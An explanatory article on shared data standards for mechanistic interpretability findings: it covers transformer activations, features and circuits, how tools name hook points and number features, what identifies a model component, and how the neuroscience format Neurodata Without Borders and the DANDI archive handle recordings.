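# Shared data standards for recording and exchanging findings about model internals

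## What findings about a model's insides are, and why their format matters

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained neural network, whereas most AI testing looks only at a model's answers. Researchers measure the numbers a model produces while it processes an input, search them for parts with a recognisable meaning, and interfere with those parts to see what changes. They record their findings in tables, lists of numbers, diagrams and sentences. A shared data standard would be an agreed way of recording these findings so that people and software outside the original team could read, compare and reuse them. Biologists have had such agreements since around 2000. As of December 2026, interpretability has a handful of standards, each covering only part of the range of findings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues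 (2026), lists established reporting practices among the things the field still needs.

### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all recent work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers that the model learned in training. Each layer of the model then reads the token's current list and adds to its values. This running list is called the residual stream.

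A layer does two things in turn. Its attention heads move information between tokens: in the phrase "the state containing Dallas is", a head can carry something about "Dallas" forward to the position of "is". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. It stretches the list of numbers into a much longer one, passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function, and squeezes the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the model's neurons. Barez and colleagues write the whole step, minus a rescaling operation, as

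$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have made their addition but before the MLP makes its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it is likely to write next. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes along the way.

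Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can work out what each head or MLP contributed to the final state. A finding can therefore be about a particular component, such as one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test case.

Single neurons are awkward units to study because many respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent one concept or function. To find features, they train a second network on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each activation using a few features out of many thousands. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates what a layer computes, so that researchers can trace links between features. The full set of features in one such network is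 its feature dictionary, and a feature can be identified only within its dictionary. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A record that refers to "feature 4,127" therefore also needs to name the dictionary.

Researchers also still disagree about which unit to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from raw neurons can be as compact and accurate as those built from SAE features. A record format that assumed either unit would therefore exclude findings that use the other.

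### The kinds of finding

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had simply memorised a similar sentence is a question about its insides. The example illustrates most kinds of finding.

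The simplest kind of finding is a recording of the activations at chosen places in a model for chosen inputs, such as the residual stream at every layer for the word "Dallas". The recording is a grid of numbers, which is useless without knowing which model, text and place in the model it came from.

A labelled feature adds an interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP neurons, then named individual features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", by looking at passages of text that activated them. They warn that the labels are very rough.

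A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by five organisations, mention probes for coordinates in space and time. A steering direction is something researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a single direction in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from refusing a request, but caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways. Probes and steering directions look much the same on disk, where each is a list of numbers plus the layer it belongs to.

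A circuit is the subset of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit by which Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, matches verbs to subjects ("The parents" calls for "are", "The parent" for "is"). They scored a candidate circuit $C$ by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

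$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, $M$ is the intact model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component averaged out. A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. About 200 neurons were enough to get close to 1.

An attribution graph is narrower because it covers only one prompt, and its weighted links are estimates of influence. For the Dallas prompt, the graph linked "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and linked those, together with "capital" features, to "say Austin". It also showed some shortcut reasoning. The graph strictly describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. They got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

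Ablation and activation patching test such hypotheses. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a typical patching score for a component $k$:

$$\Delta(k) = F(M_k(x')) - F(M(x'))$$

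where $x'$ is an altered prompt, $M_k$ is the model with $k$'s activation copied in from the original prompt, and $F$ is some measure of the output. In the Dallas case Lindsey and colleagues pushed features past zero, to a negative multiple of their normal value. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features from a parallel prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

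The newest kind of finding is a text description written by another model. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. Researchers train the pair until the reconstructed activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes ordinary English as replacing the learned dictionary in this method. For the Dallas prompt, a description might read "a question about Texas, expecting the name of a city" (an invented example). These descriptions are easy to read but hard to trust because, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they include false statements about the model's input, at a rate that does not fall with training.

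Arrays, graphs and prose all count as findings. So do the links between them, such as a record that a particular test supports a particular label for a feature.

### Four meanings of "standard"

People use the word "standard" for four different agreements, and having one does not bring the others.

A file format fixes how a program arranges data on disk so that another program can open it. Two examples are CSV, a plain table of comma-separated values, and JSON, a text notation for nested fields. Two laboratories can both save JSON and still misread each other's files if one counts layers from zero under the heading "layer" and the other counts from one under "block". A schema settles such differences by specifying, in machine-readable form, which fields a record must or may have and the type of each. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*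 (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) defines a typed record for circuits that carries the task, the model, the discovery method and its settings, the size of unit, and a score for each component.

There is some evidence that a schema makes records easier to search. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put statistics about each component of a network into typed fields, such as its identity, the concepts it responds to and its relations to other components. They then searched the records with questions in plain English. For an image classifier, 96.8% of the top five results were correct, against 20.4% for a conventional search over the same statistics. However, the networks were small, and in the version for GPT-2 two of the six fields made retrieval worse.

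An ontology is a controlled vocabulary whose terms have definitions and stated relations to each other. It determines which words go into a schema's fields. A schema can require a label without specifying whether to write "Texas", "US state: Texas" or "Lone Star State". An ontology would specify one term and also record that "say Austin" is a kind of "say a capital". Chouman and colleagues draw their concepts from fixed lists, such as the ten object classes of a standard image collection. These lists are controlled vocabularies but not ontologies, because they don't include relations between the terms.

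A minimum reporting requirement specifies what authors must disclose, but not the format. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent. Biologists published it in 2001, and it lists what others need to know to interpret and reproduce a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. For interpretability, Lin and Liu propose that any paper with a causal claim should say that the claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. In their audit of 30 papers, two coders found no dedicated section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details rather than full texts. Another audit, which searched the main text of ten papers, also found none.

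Storing findings in a shared repository does not standardize them. Users of one repository, the public interpretability website Neuronpedia, had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs there by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their review. Its operators can require a format for what they accept, which is perhaps why people confuse repositories with standards. But two graphs on the site may still rest on different units and labels.

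### Results that stay where they were made

Chouman and colleagues say that circuit diagrams, feature lists and similar tables are confined to individual studies' notebooks, which are files that mix code with its output. Their example is someone who wants to know which filters of an image classifier (roughly, its counterpart to neurons) encode "dog", and what happens when those filters are amplified. The statistics that would answer this already exist, but there is no interface for querying them. Seth and colleagues find the same problem with circuits. Each paper has its own code and incompatible format, so anyone who wants to combine one group's discovery method with another group's test has to write conversion code for that pair.

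Both groups are presenting software meant to fix the problem, which gives them a reason to overstate it. Researchers with no format to promote report similar problems. Lan and colleagues find no standard process for recording and comparing experiments, and mention two papers whose contradictory accounts of one mechanism had to be reconciled by a third. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that an update to a widely used model library changed how some layers return their activations and caused silent bugs in many experiments.

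*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reran the code of 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. A single failed item in any of three runs was enough to count, so the figure measures how often something breaks and is a poor guide to how often the conclusions are wrong. Many causes were mundane, such as missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. But in one case, the rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 where the original report had 0.66. The original run had scored only a subset of the examples, which a required field for the evaluation data would have made visible immediately.

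The Dallas result, which two other groups have repeated, gives an idea of the difficulties a second laboratory faces. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, also activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, and has shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

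Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether the three models do the same thing, for example whether the Texas step carries a similar share of the influence in each and how much goes through the shortcut. It cannot load the three results into one program and compare them. The nodes in two of the graphs are features from different dictionaries, and those in the third are raw neurons. "Texas" is a free-text label that each team applied to its own units. The wording of the prompt also differs between Claude and Gemma. Since Anthropic does not release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the laboratory cannot regenerate that result in its own format and has to compare the publications by eye.

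A common format would let the laboratory compare the prompts, weights and test results, and start to separate differences between the models from differences between the methods. It would not settle whether a feature in one model corresponds to a neuron in another, because researchers have no agreed way to decide that.

Three scientific standards from outside AI each address one part of a similar problem. Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) gives neuroscientists a common way to store recordings of brain activity together with the details of the experiment. The Gene Ontology gives biologists a vocabulary of defined and interrelated terms for describing what genes do. The Allen Brain Atlas provides reference maps of the brain on which different laboratories can locate their measurements.

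## Identifying the model and the place inside it

To check the statement "neuron 300 in layer 10 responds to Texas", a second laboratory must know exactly which model the statement is about and how the first team numbered layers and neurons. To check a recorded activation, it also needs the exact input. Research software has conventions for all of these details, but they differ between programs.

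### The model and its input

Most open models come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files. A short name does not reliably identify one set of files there. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, long accepted nicknames such as "gpt2" and "llama-7b-hf". Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new version still accepts them but shows a warning, and that full identifiers such as "openai-community/gpt2" are now preferred. Neuronpedia uses its own short names, such as "llama3.3-70b-it" in its *fall update*.

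Even a full identifier only points to a folder, and the folder's owner can replace the files. Hugging Face gives each revision of a folder its own code, which a record can cite. A checksum, a short string that software computes from a file's contents, is safer because any change to the file changes the string. The Python Package Index, the main archive of Python software, already lists checksums for the release files of NNsight, another interpretability library. A company could publish a checksum of its private weights without revealing them.

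Positions in the input can also be ambiguous. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns the eight words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens because it splits "Eiffel" into three. "Tower" is therefore the third word but the fifth token, and programs that count from zero give it the number 4. If the software adds a start-of-text marker at the front, the number becomes 5.

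Chat models also use a chat template, which wraps the user's message in markers that separate it from the model's replies and sometimes adds instructions. Templates can have settings, such as the one that the example code in vllm-lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* uses to switch off the model's "thinking" mode. Two laboratories that type the same question under different settings give the model different tokens. They can avoid confusion by recording the final list of token numbers, since that is the only text input the model receives.

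Numerical precision also matters because software can store each number in 32 bits, 16 or fewer, and fewer bits mean more rounding. The differences are usually small, but a reader who doesn't know the precision cannot tell rounding from a real discrepancy.

### One place, several names

A hook point is a named place in a model's computation where software can read or change activations. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook point passes its input through unchanged until a researcher attaches a function, which can copy, edit or replace the activations. A model's own code is a poor source of names because the names differ between types of model. In Hugging Face's code, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h`, while those of Meta's Llama are under `model.layers`.

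NNsight keeps the names in each model's code. nnterp, an add-on to NNsight, uses the same names for every model, which Dumas describes in *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* as close to Llama's. TransformerLens has its own uniform names, which changed in version 3.0. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, from August 2026, is the newest of the four tools. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 standard hook points that cover every model type the tool supports, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The table gives each tool's name for the residual stream as it leaves a model's sixth layer, numbered 5 because the count starts at zero.

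| Tool | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| NNsight | `transformer.h[5].output` | `model.layers[5].output` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` | `layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens before 3.0 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| interp-engine | `resid_post` at layer 5 | `resid_post` at layer 5 |

The older TransformerLens names are the closest to a common vocabulary. candle-mi, a separate library written in Rust, accepts them, and many of Neuronpedia's feature pages use them. But Larson asks that new code use the new names, and may drop the old ones in version 4.0. One Neuronpedia page, for a Qwen3-4B transcoder, already uses the new style.

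A layer number alone can also mislead. Neuronpedia's page for a GPT-2 dictionary labelled layer 6 lists its location as `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream entering layer 6. The page for a Gemma dictionary labelled layer 20 lists `blocks.20.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream leaving layer 20. The stream entering layer 6 is the stream leaving layer 5, so a reader who assumed both pages used the same convention would misplace one of the dictionaries by a layer. The field's heading also differs between the pages, with "Hook Point" on the first and "Hook Name" on the second.

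Someone has to translate the model's own names for each new type of model. nnterp has a list of renaming rules, and TransformerLens 3.0 has an "adapter" for each architecture. circuit-tracer, Anthropic's open-source library for making attribution graphs, can now handle any model in the Transformers library, but only after the user supplies a mapping (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). With a shared list of hook points, developers could write this mapping once for each architecture instead of repeating it for every tool.

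### What each tool changes in the model

Before version 3.0, TransformerLens's developers rewrote every model architecture to fit a single implementation. The same interpretability code therefore worked on all of them, but any difference from Hugging Face's version was a possible bug. Larson reports that the library covered roughly two dozen model families at its 2.0 release. Version 3.0, from April 2026, instead wraps Hugging Face's code and adds hook points to it, and supports 48 architectures. Descriptions of TransformerLens as a reimplementation, including the one on nnterp's current package page, are therefore out of date for new code.

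The old TransformerLens also altered the weights by default to make analysis easier. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the steps. GPT-2 applies a learned scale to the residual stream before each attention step and each MLP, and the software merges that scale into the weights that come next. It subtracts the average from the weights that write to the residual stream and from those that produce the final token scores. It also merges some of the attention heads' constants. The model still ranks the same token first, but many of its internal values change. Version 3.0 leaves the weights alone unless the researcher turns on compatibility mode. After that, the researcher can recover the raw weights only by reloading the model.

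NNsight runs the model's own code and works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common framework, but the user has to know what each part of that code returns. For example, a GPT-2 layer returns an array, while its attention step returns a tuple, a group of several items, with the array first. nnterp also preserves the original computation, but it always returns the array.

This difference was behind the silent bugs that followed an update to the Transformers library. Llama and Qwen layers had returned tuples and began to return plain arrays. Code that still asked for the first item would then get the activations for the first text in the batch, with no error message. nnterp's validation tests caught the change on the day it came out. According to Dumas, they run whenever someone loads a model and check four things:

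- The outputs have the expected shapes.
- Each head's attention probabilities, which describe how it divides its attention between tokens, add up to 1.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Causality holds when the researcher skips layers (roughly, a change affects only what the model computes afterwards).

Dumas calls these sanity checks, not guarantees. A hook that read the whole residual stream after the attention step, instead of just what attention had added, could still pass, because it would return an array of the right shape and changing that array would affect the output. The standard names also don't cover activations inside the MLP, which Dumas listed as future work. A circuit made of neurons, like the one Arora and colleagues found for matching verbs to subjects, would still have to be recorded using the model's own names.

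interp-engine takes a different route, for the sake of speed. It runs on vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, which has its own code for each type of model. Since version 0.18, vLLM has had a system for extracting what Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calls hidden states, yet another name for a model's intermediate activations. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, so Lin and colleagues added the remaining hook points. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, interp-engine gets through more than 40 times as much text per second as the Transformers library.

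### Why a shared name does not guarantee shared numbers

Because interp-engine does not run Hugging Face's code, its developers had to show that it computes the same thing. They compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of the Transformers library and other interpretability engines. They found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped to fix them. Researchers using those engines had loaded a model under its correct name and got numbers that the model does not produce. Lin does not name the engines or say how large the errors were, so the effect on published findings is unknown and could be nil.

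Preventing that would have required reference results, which a naming standard does not provide. These would consist of a fixed set of inputs and the correct activations at every hook point, which any new tool would have to reproduce within a stated tolerance. The scripts behind interp-engine's comparison could be a starting point, since they are public and its developers plan to rerun them periodically, but they belong to one of the competing tools.

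Saved values can also differ without any software error. In an invented example with three entries (the real list has 768), a layer of GPT-2 adds the values (3, 5, 10) to the residual stream. In TransformerLens' compatibility mode, the same layer adds (−3, −1, 4), because the software has altered the weights to remove the average of 6. GPT-2 subtracts the average anyway before it next uses the stream, so its answer does not change. But if two researchers both saved `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` and only one used compatibility mode, their files would differ. TransformerLens' developers recommend the altered weights for some analyses, such as tracing how each part of the model contributes to the final scores, and the raw weights for comparisons with Hugging Face.

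Old hook names can also refer to different activations in newer architectures. In most models, `hook_in` and `hook_resid_pre` both refer to the residual stream entering a layer. In models with several parallel residual streams, `hook_in` refers to the whole stack and `hook_resid_pre` only to the currently active stream, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*. In OLMo 2, which normalizes after the attention step instead of before it, several of the older names refer to the stream at a later point than they do in GPT-2.

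Even a tool's own documentation can be ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention step's output. In the notation of the layer equation, the first is $h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ and the second is only $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. The two arrays have the same shape, so a program would still run without an error if someone confused them. A usable standard would therefore define each hook point by a formula as well as a name.

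### How Neuronpedia numbers features

A feature's address has at least two parts, the layer and the feature's index in that layer's dictionary. Neuronpedia's attribution graphs can pack both into one number. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the formula, a standard mathematical device called the Cantor pairing function. For layer $\ell$ and index $i$,

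$$z = \frac{(\ell+i)(\ell+i+1)}{2} + i$$

For feature 253 in layer 12, the sum $\ell+i$ is 265. Half of 265 × 266 is 35,245, and adding 253 gives 35,498.

The formula works by grouping together all pairs with the same sum $s$. Each group occupies its own run of whole numbers, which starts at $s(s+1)/2$, and the index gives the place within the run. No two pairs share a number, so software can reverse the process by finding the group first:

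$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{\sqrt{8z+1}-1}{2} \right\rfloor, \qquad i = z - \frac{s(s+1)}{2}, \qquad \ell = s - i$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. For 35,498, the fraction is about 265.95, so $s$ is 265. Subtracting 35,245 from 35,498 leaves an index of 253, and 265 − 253 gives layer 12.

Neuronpedia requires paired numbers only when a graph draws on the feature pages on its own site. Teams that host their feature files elsewhere can put a plain index in the same field, and software can confuse the two because both are whole numbers. The example in Neuronpedia's instructions is a plain 253, in layer 0. Software that took it for a paired number would look up feature 0 in layer 22, which is also a plausible location. Each entry in the graph also lists its layer separately, so a program can catch the mistake by checking that the layers match.

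A more serious problem is that the number 35,498 does not identify the feature dictionary. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia has one set of dictionaries labelled `gemmascope-transcoder-16k` and another, `clt-hp`, with about 98,000 features. Feature 253 in layer 12 has the number 35,498 in both. The graph format requires the model's name, but its field for the dictionary set is optional.

Neuronpedia also has several GPT-2 dictionaries for the residual stream entering layer 8, including one with 12,288 features and one with 49,152. Even the number of features, or width, does not always identify a dictionary, because a team can train several of the same width that differ in the average number of features active at once. The full path of a Gemma dictionary on Neuronpedia therefore includes that average too.

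### The smallest unambiguous identifier

Naming a component and reproducing an activation need different amounts of information. For a component, four items should be enough:

1. The checksum of the model's weights.
2. The hook point, including the layer, and the version of the list of names it comes from.
3. The kind of unit and its index, such as "neuron 300" or "feature 253".
4. For a feature, the checksum of its dictionary.

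A record of an activation also needs the token IDs, the position, the numerical precision, any processing of the weights, and the program and version that ran the model. Including the tokenizer and chat template helps human readers but is redundant, because the token IDs already reflect both. No existing standard appears to require all the necessary details.

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a machine with less memory. If someone publishes the quantized weights as a new file, the checksum changes, as it should, because the activations change too. Some programs instead quantize the original file while loading it. The checksum then stays the same and only the precision entry records the difference, so that entry has to name the quantization method as well as the number of bits. TransformerLens' developers were still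 working out how to support quantized loading when they released version 3.0.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, also produces new weights and a new checksum. Some teams distribute only a small file of changes, called an adapter, to apply on top of the original weights, so the identifier needs a checksum for each. A researcher can also apply a feature dictionary from the original model to the fine-tuned one. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a separately adjusted dictionary for the chat version of each model, so "feature 253" could come from either the original dictionary or the adjusted one. A record should include the dictionary's checksum, to show which one the researcher used, and name the model it was trained on. Identifiers can't establish whether neuron 300 still does the same job after fine-tuning, because that requires matching components between models.

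Mixture-of-experts models are the hardest case. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. "Neuron 300 in layer 10" is ambiguous because every expert has a neuron 300, so the index must include the expert's number. Even a complete address may not be enough to reproduce the activation. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a tiny rounding difference can make the router pick a different expert, after which the results diverge much further. In a test on the open model Mixtral at 16-bit precision, the errors in the final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. TransformerLens' developers recommend higher precision or unprocessed weights to reduce such errors. A record of an expert's neuron should therefore list which experts the router chose. Otherwise, a second laboratory might find that its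 neuron 300 never ran and not know whether the first team had made a mistake or the router had picked a different expert.

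## Storing recordings: Neurodata Without Borders

An identifier specifies where in a model a measurement came from, but a second laboratory also needs the measurement itself, in a file it can open and interpret. Neuroscientists have worked on the equivalent problem since 2014, when a consortium of research organisations founded Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), a common standard for recordings of brain cells. NWB files now hold recordings from flies, mice and people. DANDI Archive's *Place Cells in Space* (2026) describes NWB recordings from three rats that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1998.

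Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Researchers detect these with thin electrodes, or film cells that glow when active. Both methods produce mostly grids of numbers, with places along one side and times along the other. In *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science* (2022), the developers' main account of NWB, Rübel, Tritt and colleagues argue that computer scientists solved the storage of such grids long ago. The hard part is the metadata, the information that gives the numbers meaning, such as which animal they came from, where each electrode was and what the animal was doing. Even members of one laboratory often described their experiments differently.

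### Why the developers replaced NWB 1.0

The pilot project ran from 2014 to 2015, mostly with money from the Kavli Foundation, a private science funder. It produced a draft standard, NWB 1.0. Rübel and colleagues say it was too narrow to cover the range of experiments and unreliable in practice because it lacked dependable software for reading and writing files.

NIX, another format, had the opposite weakness. It had working software and could hold any annotated scientific data, but each laboratory had to decide for itself how to describe an electrode or a stimulus. Files from different laboratories therefore differed in structure and naming, which made them hard to combine. (Rübel and colleagues are judging a rival here, and one of their reviewers complained that an early draft misrepresented previous efforts.)

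A specific schema makes files comparable but excludes experiments that its designers did not foresee. The NWB 2.0 team tried to avoid this problem by combining a specific core schema with a formal way to extend it. The redesign began in 2017, and the first full release came out in January 2019. Berkeley Lab, where several of the developers work, announced a $2 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for the new version.

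### How the format works

NWB 2.0 separates the language for writing schemas, the schema, the storage on disk and the software that researchers use, so its developers can change one without rewriting the others.

The schema language has four building blocks. A group is like a folder, a dataset is an array, an attribute is a small label attached to either, and a link points to something elsewhere. The schema uses these to define types of object, and a new type can inherit the fields of an older one. This is a simplified version of the definition for a voltage recording:

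```yaml
neurodata_type_def: ElectricalSeries
neurodata_type_inc: TimeSeries
datasets:
  - name: data
    dtype: numeric
    dims: [num_times, num_channels]
  - name: electrodes
    neurodata_type_inc: DynamicTableRegion
```

The first line names the new type. The second makes it a kind of `TimeSeries`, the general type for data sampled over time, so it inherits fields for the unit of measurement and the sample times. The new type also has an `electrodes` field, which points to a table with one row per electrode, giving its location and characteristics. Software can use this table to find where in the brain any column of the array was recorded.

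A file can list a time for every sample. If the samples are evenly spaced, it needs only a start time $t_0$ and a sampling rate $r$, and the time of sample $k$, counting from zero, is

$$t_k = t_0 + \frac{k}{r}$$

All the recordings in a file refer to the same clock. Suppose electrodes take 30,000 samples a second from time 0, and a camera takes 30 frames a second starting at 0.5 seconds. Sample 90,000 and frame 75 both fall at 3 seconds, so a researcher who notices a burst of spikes can check what the animal was doing at that moment.

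Other types cover stimuli such as images and sounds, the animal's position, and microscope videos. A trials table has a row for each repetition of a task, with its start and stop times and any other columns the experiment needs, such as whether the animal chose correctly. The same file can hold both raw data and processed results, such as the output of spike sorting, in which software works out which cell probably produced each spike.

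Most NWB files use HDF5, a general format that arranges large arrays in nested folders. The alternative is Zarr, which stores an array as many small pieces and is convenient for cloud storage. Zarr support was only a prototype in 2022 but is now a standard option. Both formats can compress an array without changing its values. DANDI Archive tested compression on about half a minute of recording, a million samples from a probe with 384 channels. The uncompressed file took up 768 MB. Zstandard, a compression method, reduced it to 355 MB in about 3 seconds on a moderate setting. A related method on its most thorough setting took 109 seconds to reduce it to 325 MB.

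Researchers seldom work with HDF5 directly. They use PyNWB, a Python library, or MatNWB, its MATLAB counterpart. Each library can read files created with the other.

If the core schema has no suitable type, a laboratory can write an extension in the same schema language. Rübel and colleagues describe one for computer simulations of brain tissue. Its `Compartments` table describes each part of each simulated cell. Its `CompartmentSeries`, another kind of `TimeSeries`, holds the simulated voltages and links each voltage's position in the array to an entry in that table.

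Laboratories share extensions in a public catalogue, and the owners of a popular one can propose adding it to the core schema. NWB's technical advisory board evaluates the proposal, a working group of likely users tests it, and the community can comment before NWB accepts it. This lets the developers see how a new type works in several laboratories before everyone has to support it.

NWB also has a validator, which compares a file with the schema and reports missing fields or values of the wrong type. A separate program, NWB Inspector, checks for likely mistakes, such as an array whose time axis seems to be in the wrong place. Neither program can detect whether the researcher entered the wrong brain region.

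### One session, from raw file to published entry

Leslie Claar and colleagues at the Allen Institute studied how anaesthesia changes the brain's response to stimulation. They sent electrical pulses into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in mice that were awake or anaesthetised. They recorded the response with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up the combined activity of many cells, and with Neuropixels probes, which have hundreds of recording sites along a thin shank.

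A session like this typically starts as separate files for the probe voltages, the EEG, the log of pulses and possibly a video of the animal. The voltages are in the recording system's own format, and conversion software copies them into an `ElectricalSeries`. Someone then has to add whatever the raw files lack, such as details of the animal and the electrodes' positions. After spike sorting, the researchers add the spike times to the NWB file, along with the times of the pulses and of the awake and anaesthetised periods.

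The researchers can then submit the file to DANDI (Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration), a public archive that uses NWB as its main format. They register a dataset, or "Dandiset", on the website, then run `dandi organize` on their own computer to rename the files by animal and session, for example `sub-mouse0_ses-sessionid0_image.nwb`.

HDF5 cannot use the efficient compression of ordinary video formats, so videos stay in separate files and the NWB file contains only their paths. Renaming the files would break those paths, so the command can also update the paths.

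The researchers run `dandi validate` to check the files and `dandi upload` to send them to the DANDI archive. The archive extracts details such as the species and the type of recording, so that others can search by them. The researchers can keep adding data to the draft. When they publish a version, DANDI freezes it and assigns it a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference that papers can cite.

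Claar's team published its data as Dandiset 000458 alongside its paper in June 2023. By November, Richard Burman, Paul Brodersen and colleagues at the University of Oxford had used the data to study a different question. They had found that anaesthesia changes how cells respond to one of the brain's main inhibitory signals, and wanted to know how this affects a whole network. Their computer model predicted that cells would fire less in step when an animal was awake. They found the same pattern in Claar's recordings of 662 neurons from 16 mice, without having to repeat the experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different anaesthetics, and Claar's team stimulated deep layers of the cortex while the Oxford group made its own recordings in a shallower one.

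### How much data, and how much reuse

When the journal eLife first sent Rübel and colleagues' paper to reviewers, DANDI had 71 datasets totaling 18 TB. By early 2026, it had more than 450 datasets in NWB format, according to Neurodata Without Borders' *NeuroDataReHack 2026*. Neurodata Without Borders' *Supporting NWB*, whose figures date from January 2026 or earlier, lists over 398 TB of data in more than 120,000 files, and 231 publications that reuse data. Standard fields also let software combine datasets automatically. For instance, the software described in DANDI Archive's *Introducing DANDI Atlas Explorer* (2026) reads electrode positions from mouse recordings and places them on a shared map of the brain.

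The figures come from NWB itself and are better evidence that data is available than that people use it. Researchers have downloaded over 2 petabytes, about five times the size of the collection, but some of those downloads may have led to nothing. Ashley Juavinett, a neurobiologist who wrote an online textbook about working with NWB data, told The Transmitter in *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff* that early effort had gone into converting datasets to the format and that use had not yet caught up. According to *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, many researchers don't know how to access the data or struggle to find relevant data.

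NWB has tried to encourage reuse with an annual workshop that teaches researchers to analyse other people's recordings. The Kavli Foundation's *Kavli Announces 2025 NeuroData Discovery Grant Recipients* describes grants for projects that come out of the workshop. Reuse has therefore needed its own training and funding, on top of the cost of publishing the data.

The Space Shuttle recordings are an example of what conversion can add to old data. In April 1998, James Knierim, Bruce McNaughton and Gina Poe recorded from place cells in three rats in orbit. These cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The rats pulled themselves along two tracks, one of which twisted through three dimensions so that three right turns brought them back to the start. The researchers found that the cells could still form stable maps of space without gravity, although they may have needed more time or experience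 than on Earth.

DANDI published the recordings in February 2026. The entry, DANDI Archive's *Three-dimensional spatial selectivity of hippocampal neurons during space flight* (2026), has eight files totalling 31 MB, a DOI, and a licence that lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the source. An accompanying notebook uses each cell's spikes and the rat's position to recalculate where the cell fired. The resulting maps closely resemble the original ones, but the peak firing rates differ because the two analyses smoothed the data differently.

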